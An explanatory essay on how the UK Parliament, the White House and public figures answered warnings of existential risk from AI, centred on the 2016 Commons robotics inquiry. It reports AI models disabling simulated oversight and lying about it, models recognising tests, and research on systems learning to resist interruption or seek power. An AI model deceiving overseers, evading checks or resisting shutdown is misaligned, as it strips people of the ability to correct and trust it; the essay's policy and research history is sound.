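# How Parliaments, Political Leaders and the Public Have Responded to Warnings of Existential Risk from AI

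## The warnings and the ways a parliament can answer them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically damage its prospects. The worry is about as old as computing, and was raised by Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. It reached a wide public in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk began to talk about it, and reached parliaments soon afterwards. Legislators, ministers and heads of government have since held inquiries, debates and summits. In the autumn of 2026, some legislators brought bills to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The UK Parliament has left the fullest record, though much of it concerns jobs, skills, ethics or national security, and rather little concerns extinction.

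### The argument

The basic argument is that companies may build AI systems that are more capable than people, and that those systems may have goals that differ from ours. People may then lose control of them and be unable to get it back.

The first step is partly about speed. In 1965 Good described a machine that could improve its own design, with each improvement making it better at the next, until it would far surpass human intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) includes this runaway process in its reconstruction of the argument, though other versions omit it.

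The second step rests on the fact that developers train these systems and cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, without improving the answers. A system can also learn an unintended goal when the target is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Specialists call a system with unintended goals "misaligned".

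The third step explains why a very capable misaligned system might be harmful, even though one that steers towards the wrong coin is not. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has money, computing power and influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system pursuing the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, whatever the goal was. It would not have to be conscious to do so, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that it would as a common misconception.

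The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the argument a more careful form, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates as six claims:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
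4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of the six numbers. Someone who gives every claim 80 per cent ends up at about 26 per cent, while someone who gives any one claim 1 per cent ends up at 1 per cent at most. This is one reason why informed people's estimates differ so much.

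Two other routes to disaster are often confused with this one. People could use AI to make weapons, especially pathogens. Or they could hand over so many decisions to systems so fast and opaque that human oversight becomes a formality, even if no system resists it.

### Grounds for doubt

Thorstad, a sceptic, disputes claims 3 and 4. He grants that power would help an AI system reach its goals, but argues that this does not mean the system would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Money would help Thorstad reach his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He doubts that a very intelligent system would lack such scruples. To illustrate, he used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad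 put the example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's answers in conversation are a weak test, because a model that gives the right answer may still act differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory cases in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. These experiments may not show much about ordinary use, however, because that instruction pushes models strongly in one direction.

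In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and would carry over to real deployment. No study scored high on the last criterion. Overall, they judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, and the two studies of self-replication pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. That last grade already looks out of date, because the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models regularly identified test prompts as tests. The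 same report judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. But the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so reassuring findings of this kind soon go out of date.

Another objection is that talk of extinction, whether or not the argument behind it is sound, draws attention away from near-term harms, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and misinformation, and suits technology companies that would rather discuss the future than their present conduct. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these causal claims. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, to $25.2 billion by one count, but the release of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings of extinction do, and the executives who signed a 2023 statement on extinction did so alongside many academics and others who lacked that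 motive. (Uuk, a co-author of both papers, works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit devoted to existential risks.) Their reply does not fully answer the objection in the case of a parliament, because debating time is limited and an hour spent on one subject is unavailable for others.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast and compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. About two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, such as whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects, or whether a failure would leave anyone a second chance, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy denies. Only 19 per cent concerned facts about the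 present, and 11 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts, but the result is a problem for legislators because parliamentary inquiries are good at collecting facts about the present.

### The first warnings, 2014 and 2015

Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent in the spring of 2014, prompted by a Hollywood film about an uploaded mind. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Its short-term impact depends on who controls it, they argued, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small nonprofit institutes was studying the problem. They mentioned a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons but asked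 nothing directly of governments. In its announcement, the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) fairly described the article as "a call for more research".

Musk went further that October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that with it "we're summoning the demon". In the full answer, which Salon (2014) printed, he also said he was coming to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international. Time magazine reported this as a call for an international regulatory framework, which is stronger than his hedged remark.

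The most famous warning came in December, when a reporter asked Hawking about the new software that helped him speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted his answer: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He proposed no remedy. The same report quoted Rollo Carpenter, a software developer who expected humans to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

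Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, voiced his concern on 28 January 2015, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A Reddit user had asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* gives his full answer, in which he said he was "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to do many of our jobs first, which would be good "if we manage it well", and the danger to come a few decades later, but he, too, did not ask governments to act.

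So a legislator who took all four warnings seriously in 2015 had only one tentative sentence, from Musk, to act on. The warnings and the coverage of them also raised a more familiar subject, jobs. The four scientists mentioned economic "dislocation" between weapons and loss of control, the BBC mentioned the loss of millions of jobs alongside the end of mankind, and Gates began with jobs. Job losses were therefore already part of the discussion when Hawking's and Musk's words appeared in a House of Commons inquiry soon afterwards.

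### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that includes a diagnosis (what the problem is) and a response (what someone should do about it). At least four offices in the British government could handle the warning that people may lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, depending on how the warning is framed.

| Frame | Diagnosis | Who would answer | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
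| Extinction | Humanity may lose control for good | The Prime Minister, with the Foreign Secretary | A treaty, or a moratorium: an agreed halt until stated conditions are met |
| Jobs | Machines that outperform people will replace them at work | Ministers for work and education | Retraining, income support |
| Ethics | Machines will act on values that nobody has checked | The technology minister and regulators | Codes of conduct, audits |
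| National security | Systems outside anyone's control could threaten the state | The Home Secretary | Testing, intelligence work |

If a question about the risk of extinction goes to the employment minister, the minister will give a competent answer about employment, and the risk will drop out of the discussion without anyone having denied it.

The reframing began at once, when ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* presented his remarks at MIT as a warning about "national and international security". A later example is the question that Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, put down for January 2026 on keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library explains that Fairfax based it on a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Hawking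 had the same fear, but it is much harder for a minister to laugh off when it comes from a spy chief who has expressly disowned "Hollywood movie scenarios".

### What a parliament can do

The mildest response available to a parliament is the oral question, which a member puts to a minister in the chamber. The standing orders of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, limit these questions to requests for information, forbid debate on them and require any follow-up to stay on the original subject (UK Parliament, 2025). The minister has to reply, but no one can force the minister to give a good answer. In 2001, the Speaker of the Commons told a frustrated MP that he was "not responsible for ministerial answers" (Hansard, 2001), and MPs who complain today get the same response.

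A question for short debate, also in the Lords, allows more discussion. Several peers speak, and UK Parliament's *Questions for Short Debate* explains that the government replies at the end. There is normally no vote, according to the guide *Debates in the House of Lords*. Peers can therefore make a minister state a position on superintelligence, but they cannot make the minister change it.

A select committee inquiry is slower and much more thorough. The committee is a cross-party group of legislators from outside the government. It usually starts by publishing terms of reference, the list of questions it means to answer, then invites written evidence, questions witnesses in person and reports with recommendations. The committee's questions can fix how the issue is framed, because witnesses answer what they are asked. Chairs also like every member to support the report, according to the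 Institute for Government's *Select committees*. The claim that AI poses an existential risk divides experts so badly that it may well be softened to win that support.

Committees can "send for persons, papers and records", but they cannot use this power on ministers, MPs or peers, and they can compel only witnesses who are within the UK, as White, a specialist on Parliament, points out. They therefore cannot compel the head of an AI company who stays in California. Even within the UK, they have little power to enforce a summons. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, declined to appear before an inquiry into fake news. The Commons formally admonished him in April 2019, but less than four months later he was the Prime Minister's chief political adviser.

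Governments have committed to answering every committee report within 60 days, but often take longer. The response must address the report but need not accept any of it. A general election also ends Commons committees and their inquiries, and any draft report that members have not agreed stays unpublished until a new committee decides what to do with it.

Only legislation is binding, and a legislator who is not a minister can propose it through a private member's bill. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, members introduced 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, a little over 4 per cent, became law. Three quarters of those came from MPs who had won a place in the annual ballot. Five began in the Lords, and another five under the ten minute rule, which lets an MP make a brief speech for a bill. The Commons usually considers private members'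 bills on only 13 Fridays in a session, when an opponent can talk until time runs out unless 100 MPs vote to end the debate. A bill that requires new public money, as one creating an AI regulator surely would, also needs a resolution that only the government can move.

Most sponsors know this, and bring a bill to get publicity, find out who supports them and push the government to act. This occasionally works. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting", the taking of photographs under people's clothes, by objecting to it. The government then brought in its own law.

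## 2014 to 2017: the Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence

A select committee of the House of Commons opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March 2016, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The inquiry's report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), traces the inquiry to the committee's "evidence checks" rather than to Hawking's and Musk's warnings. In these checks, the MPs asked the government for short statements of the evidence behind its policies, and the government could not produce one for AI.

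AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, may have influenced the inquiry's timing. The program, built by the London company Google DeepMind, had finished beating him by four games to one a week earlier. Donnelly (2016), who wrote to the committee for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, thought the match partly explained the recent attention to AI.

The MPs also had a grievance about industrial policy. The web page for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* introduces robotics as one of the "Eight Great Technologies" in which the government expected Britain to lead the world. Ministers had agreed in March 2015 to set up a leadership council for the field, but a year later they had not done so.

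The terms of reference asked for evidence on four subjects:

1. what robotics and AI would do to jobs, and whether the government was preparing for the change in skills and training;
2. whether the UK was exploiting the social and economic opportunities;
3. whether research funding was keeping the UK at the forefront, and what more the government should do;
4. what social, legal and ethical issues the technologies raised, and how to address them.

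Three of the four concern jobs or national advantage. Concerns about losing control of AI had to go under the fourth, alongside the insurance of driverless cars and the privacy of medical records. Some of the 67 written submissions raised them, including a joint one from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute.

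### The hearing of 24 May 2016

In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, cited Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" in her first question. She contrasted it with the view that general AI was decades away and asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society's working group, what was realistic. Jennings said that narrow AI was already in everyone's phone and that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Two questions later, Blackwood asked how to overcome "potential fears and misunderstandings", already treating the warning as a problem of public confidence.

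Other members repeatedly raised the fear of losing control of AI. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether people feared that "we are creating an entity" that "we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for public research funders, replied that such fears were understandable and that regulation would help. He added that driverless cars on trial in California had fewer accidents than cars with drivers. Their accident record has little bearing on whether people could control a system more capable than they are.

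Dowd got a fuller answer when he asked about systems that keep learning after release. Jennings explained that engineers can prove certain things about ordinary software, such as that it will never take a particular action, because the software stays the same. He said nobody really knew how to do this in general for software that adapts, and that the problem needed basic research.

Then Graham Stringer, also Labour, apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question" and asked whether there was any danger, even in the medium term, of AI getting out of control like Skynet, the film's weapons system. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought it unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time. But he warned that if the committee went "too much down the sci-fi route" it would miss what mattered, "the impact now on jobs and growth". Jennings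 said it would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. When Stringer observed that the panel was not ruling it out, Nelson answered that good regulation would prevent those scenarios. A little later Matt Warman, a Conservative, said "Setting aside the Skynet problem" and asked about jobs.

The politicians raised the subject and the scientists put it aside, the reverse of what one might expect. The scientists had some incentive to talk about growth. At the same hearing, Nelson estimated that a national robotics programme would need "hundreds of millions" of pounds in public and other investment, and Buckingham called that "peanuts". The scientists may well have believed what they said, though, since AI in 2016 was narrow and AlphaGo could only play Go.

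Blackwood asked to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss for a moment" before the one witness whose job was to study existential risk had spoken.

He was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, who appeared with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against certain weapons. Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that several surveys had asked AI researchers when machines would reach human level in almost all domains. The average expert gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of happening in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, though they also know it better than outsiders do.

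These figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance, because most people in the room could expect to be alive in 2045. Cotton-Barratt did not point out the conflict, and nobody asked him about it. He twice agreed with the previous panel, about the benefits that AI would soon bring and about how widely it would eventually spread. However, the surveys concerned the arrival of human-level AI, so a witness could accept them and still think that such AI would be harmless.

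Blackwood then cited to Moyes the 10 per cent figure and the statement by Hawking and his co-authors that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and asked whether this was "a helpful way for the debate to continue". Moyes replied that he had no idea about the future of general intelligence, which was not his field, and talked about weapons instead. Cotton-Barratt explained that Hawking's point was about the size of the change. He argued that if AI was going to transform society, it deserved attention now, even if that was decades away.

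He said it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But when they made rules for the systems of the next few years, they should ask whether the rules would still work if those systems became radically more capable, because arrangements tend to stick once they are in place. This was a cautious position for someone from an institute devoted to existential risk, and it gave the committee a respectable reason not to propose a law.

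Blackwood asked why so few people were working on ways to verify what a learning system would do, and whether it was too early for such work. Cotton-Barratt said that for most technologies it would be, because researchers learn more once they have something built to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme that people should prepare for powerful systems before they existed. Chris Green, a Conservative, asked how designers could align a machine's values with human ones, and learned that researchers were still drawing up their research agendas.

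Cotton-Barratt did little to press his side's main request, the commission on AI that the four institutes had asked for in writing. When Warman asked whether AI needed an ethics council in addition to the one the government had promised for data science, Cotton-Barratt said that the data council was probably about right for now and that Parliament might need to revisit the question in a few years.

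### The second hearing and the jobs estimate

On 28 June the committee heard about work, education and industry, and no one from the existential-risk institutes gave evidence. The transcript for that day, also published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), begins with the same question about general-purpose machines. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, called them "a very distant prospect". Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte said that interest in advanced AI could distract people from the automation already under way in offices. Blackwood called this "a very helpful comment".

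In a 2014 study with Deloitte, Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Benedikt Frey produced the best-known figure in the inquiry, an estimate that 35 per cent of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Knowles-Cutler told the MPs that the estimate was based only on what the technology could do. It did not account for social and political resistance, how hard the machines would be to install, or whether they would cost less than the workers. It was therefore not a forecast of unemployment.

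Deloitte calculated that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable to automation than those paying £100,000 or more. The share of jobs with a high chance of automation was 74 per cent in transport and storage, 59 per cent in wholesale and retail, and 28 per cent in health and social work. Knowles-Cutler was cheerful about technology's past effect on employment. By Deloitte's count, it had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and helped to create 3.5 million, which paid on average £10,000 more. Osborne did not dispute this, but he worried that a lorry driver who lost a job to a driverless vehicle might find only worse-paid work. He also thought this wave of automation could differ from earlier ones because algorithms were beginning to do cognitive work, such as that of junior lawyers and accountants.

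Control came up again near the end of the panel, when Tania Mathias, a Conservative, asked how anyone could verify that a system which learns and plans was still doing what its designers intended. She called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne replied, "I do not think it is a Hollywood question", and said the question was critical to machine learning and the subject of much current research. He criticised deep learning, the technique behind the most striking recent successes, because he thought it especially hard to verify. Mathias then asked whether anyone could build intelligence aligned with human values. Osborne said the difficulty was understanding what human values are.

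Dowd raised a real, if minor, example of a system behaving in ways its makers had not intended. Earlier that year Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to make vile remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Dowd asked Dave Coplin, the company's "chief envisioning officer", how so many clever people had failed to foresee this. Coplin said that a computer scientist absorbed in building such a system does not imagine that anyone will want to pervert it. The committee did not mention Tay in its report.

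### What reached the report

Blackwood left the chair in July, and Mathias took over temporarily. On 13 September five MPs met and agreed all 99 paragraphs of the draft. Stringer and Dowd, who had pressed the witnesses hardest about control, did not attend. The committee published the report on 12 October.

In paragraph 6 of its report, the committee quoted the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". It had just explained that computers translate languages without understanding them, that doing better would take general AI, and that experts disagreed about when or whether it would come. The next paragraph is about robots, and a reader would learn that eminent people took highly intelligent machines seriously but not what they feared. The report does not mention Musk, and the word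 "existential" appears only in the name of the Cambridge centre.

The members used the institutes' evidence, but mostly for purposes other than assessing existential risk. They quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo's unexplained moves, the transparency of decisions, patients' privacy and Britain's "intellectual leadership". In the chapter on employment, they quoted the Global Priorities Project's point that mechanisation had not reduced employment in the long run. They also cited a lecture by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as evidence that AI could manage only "specialised tricks".

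The Future of Humanity Institute had asked for industry and government regulators, as well as a standing body of researchers, ethicists, companies and ministers, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed the institute. The committee took up the proposal for a standing body but declined the one for regulators.

| Raised in evidence | Treatment in the report |
|---|---|
| 35 per cent of UK jobs at high risk of automation | Printed with its caveats; recommendations on skills |
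| Hawking and colleagues on highly intelligent machines | One quotation, without the danger |
| Surveys giving human-level AI a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s | Absent |
| Verifying what learning systems will do | A short section; no request for research money |
| Aligning machines' values with human ones | Absent |
| New law to keep humans choosing the targets of weapons | Three paragraphs; no recommendation |
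| Regulators for AI | "Too soon" for sector-wide regulation |
| A standing commission | Recommended |

The "Safety and Control" part of the chapter on ethics and law is the closest the committee came to discussing existential risk. It begins with verification. Several witnesses had written that the usual methods of checking software fail for systems that change while in use, and the MPs agreed that designers needed ways to prevent "unwanted, or unpredictable, behaviours". They mentioned two pieces of research from June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the two, was written by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, and listed ways AI systems might go wrong and how engineers might prevent them.

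The other was a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. It addressed a problem that follows from the argument about instrumental convergence. A system that earns rewards for completing a task may learn that people sometimes interrupt it and that it earns more when they cannot. The researchers wanted people to be able to interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The committee quoted this aim but did not explain why a machine might resist being switched off, so a reader could easily mistake the work for a hardware problem. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher Stuart Armstrong had worked on the switch, reprinted the passage in its own account of the report.

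The chapter then turns to more familiar problems, such as bias and liability. It gives the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Two academics from the University of Nottingham told the MPs that any system that learns from data can pick up bias from the choice of training examples, and the committee quoted The New York Times's point that a system trained mostly on white faces will recognise other faces less well. If a driverless car swerves to avoid one accident and causes another, the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner might be to blame. The Law Society warned that leaving this to the courts would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. The government had just proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover cars that were driving themselves. The committee also set out Moyes's case for meaningful human control of autonomous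 weapons and the government's view that existing humanitarian law was enough, but did not choose between them.

The commission was the institutes' main gain. They had asked for a "Warnock-Style" one, after the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. That precedent included a firm limit on research, because her committee proposed that no human embryo be kept alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament later made this law. Jennings had praised the precedent in May because it involved the public early, which the government had failed to do with genetically modified crops. A scientist who thought general AI was impossibly remote could therefore support the same body as the institutes most worried about it, which surely helped the proposal win the approval of a committee that prefers consensus.

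The MPs recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would study the implications of "recent and potential developments", set out principles, and advise ministers on any regulation required on limits to AI's "progression". The reference to limits is the closest the report comes to Hawking's concern, since it allows that someone might have to stop AI from advancing past some point.

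The committee left them out of its own summary, which says the commission's job is to identify principles, advise the government and foster public dialogue. Mathias did not mention them either when she described the commission in remarks printed in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. In the committee's press release, which appeared as WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), she said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled Star Wars, although UKTN (2016) also quoted her as saying "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

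### Deflection or translation

The committee can be read as having deflected the alarm, since it responded to a warning that people might lose control of very capable machines by asking for a digital strategy. A kinder reading is that it could not settle whether Hawking was right, so it turned his warning into practical steps, such as developing better tests and setting up a body to keep watch.

The jobs estimate helps distinguish between these explanations. Frey and Osborne's 35 per cent and Cotton-Barratt's 10 per cent both reached the committee through Oxford researchers. Both were uncertain, and both concerned roughly the same years, since 10 to 20 years from 2014 is 2024 to 2034. The MPs printed the first with its caveats and omitted the second. Remoteness and uncertainty therefore cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the jobs figure addressed the first of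 the committee's own questions and led directly to demands on a minister, while the survey figure did neither. This favours deflection, though much of the deflection took place in March, when the committee wrote its terms of reference, before any witness had spoken.

Good evidence also supports the kinder reading. Verification is a real part of the control problem, as Osborne had told the MPs. Cotton-Barratt, the witness most concerned about existential risk, had advised them not to legislate on the long term, so the finding that it was "too soon" for sector-wide rules followed his advice. The commission's remit covered potential developments and limits, and work on these would have been useful whether or not the worst fears proved right.

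The practical version kept the research problem but left out the reason for acting early. Cotton-Barratt had argued for starting verification research in 2016 because the stakes might be extreme, and he conceded that otherwise it would make sense to wait. The committee listed verification among six issues that needed "ongoing monitoring", alongside bias and privacy. In its recommendations on research, it asked for a robotics leadership council, a national strategy and a robotics institute, but not for money to make AI safe. The commission fits the kinder reading, but most of the rest of the report looks like polite deflection, with a good deal of help from the expert witnesses.

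### The government's reply

In a letter of 21 October to Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair, the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the report and offered to take a leading role, Tech Monitor reported. On the same day the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, sent Theresa May its own report on robotics and AI. It recommended that the UK focus on key challenges, invest in facilities that turn research into products, and train more people. It also warned that China, Japan and others were pursuing the same markets.

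May's answer, in a letter dated 30 November (10 Downing Street, 2016), shows what had reached the top of government. She described the MPs' report as "making the case for increased coordination and direction through a government strategy" and as stressing the importance of science and mathematics skills. This fairly describes about half of the report, the half that matched what her advisers had just told her.

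Ministers looked to the learned societies on questions of governance. On the day the MPs published their report, the Royal Society (2016) drew attention to its review of data governance with the British Academy. When an MP asked in December whether the recommendations of a White House report on AI applied to the UK, the business department pointed to the same review and to the Royal Society's work on machine learning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Data governance is about who may collect and use information, and how. It overlaps with privacy and bias, but very little with whether AI should advance past a certain point.

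The government replied formally to the committee on 16 January 2017. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, the two academics who led the data review, responded in a joint statement published by both the Royal Society (2017) and the British Academy (2017). They welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. Such a signal committed the government to very little, and ministers never set up the standing commission at the Turing Institute. They were also slow to meet less controversial requests. The digital strategy, which the MPs had wanted "without delay", was still unpublished that month, and Silicon UK's *MPs ‘Disappointed’ At Lack Of Government Digital Strategy* describes an open letter in which Metcalfe complained about the delay.

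The inquiry closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. By then, several of its members were pursuing the subject through an all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal body that could not require ministers to respond. Metcalfe was its co-chair, and the Big Innovation Centre (2017), which published the group's findings, lists Green and Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party member of the committee, among those involved.

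The government eventually created new institutions. In a later Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), a minister said that the government had commissioned a review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, published an industrial strategy and chosen a chair for an AI Council. By June 2018, when it answered the Lords committee on AI in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *AI in the UK* (2018), it had also set up or planned an Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre, which was to advise ministers on the ethics of data and AI, came closest to the commission the MPs had wanted. But according to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), the three bodies were together meant to make the UK "a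 global leader on AI", which is a different purpose from advising on limits.

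## 2016 to 2021: answers to the first warnings in Washington, Brussels and the House of Lords

On 12 October 2016, the day the Commons committee published its report on robotics, the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. Unlike the MPs, the council's officials described the fear in detail: machines would improve their own design until nobody could understand or control them, leaving humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

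### The White House's reasons

The council gave two reasons. The first was that general AI was at least decades away, which it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Yet in a passage reprinted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That estimate is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. The council did warn that such predictions were highly uncertain, and it at least printed the survey figure, whereas the MPs had left out a similar one.

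The council's second reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. If so, officials did not need to decide whether Musk was right. The council recommended tackling the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and investing in research on longer-term ones.

The argument works for measures that demand little and are worth having anyway, such as safety research, but not for measures that require large sacrifices. No government would negotiate a treaty to halt the development of AI just to protect privacy, so whether to seek one depends heavily on whether the fears are justified. The council was not considering any policies that would differ, so it could say that the policies were the same. This position was reasonable while general AI looked decades away, but it depended on that forecast.

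President Barack Obama gave a similar answer in an interview with Wired magazine, extracts of which were published by the Future of Humanity Institute. Asked about Musk's and Bostrom's fear that AI would outpace human understanding, Obama began with "the more immediate concern" that someone might use a specialised algorithm to bring down the stock market or break into nuclear systems. He had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry about hostile actors instead. When Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, said that general AI would take a dozen or two breakthroughs and that people could watch for them, Obama joked that somebody just had to stay close to the power cord.

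The White House science office had already asked the public for comments on AI, and it published the 161 replies in September. In one reply, Bostrom explained that the cord might not be enough because a system may learn to resist interruption, the problem behind DeepMind's "kill switch". He proposed research on this problem and on how to supervise a system when feedback is scarce, how to stop it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways, and how it could infer what people want.

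Other respondents thought the subject was a distraction. A centre at the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, though the argument for existential risk does not depend on sentience. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. This went further than anything the White House proposed on superintelligence.

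Obama was more serious elsewhere in the interview, where he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. The council had asked researchers what those might be, and they gave three kinds of answer:

1. A single system handles broader and less structured tasks, such as all the housework that a person can do.
2. A single method does work that used to require several different ones.
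3. Researchers solve particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new kinds of task.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on controlling superintelligent machines, called the report "very promising" and was pleased that the government had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the council's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

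The White House's next report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), was about jobs. The council had asked for a study of AI's economic effects by the end of the year, and the report appeared on 20 December. The subject also suited the President, who had listed lost jobs, inequality and lower wages as the downsides to work out, according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*.

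### Senator Cruz and Skynet

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI. His opening statement, printed in full in the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covered growth, health care, driverless cars and privacy. The danger he emphasized was that the United States might cede its lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments".

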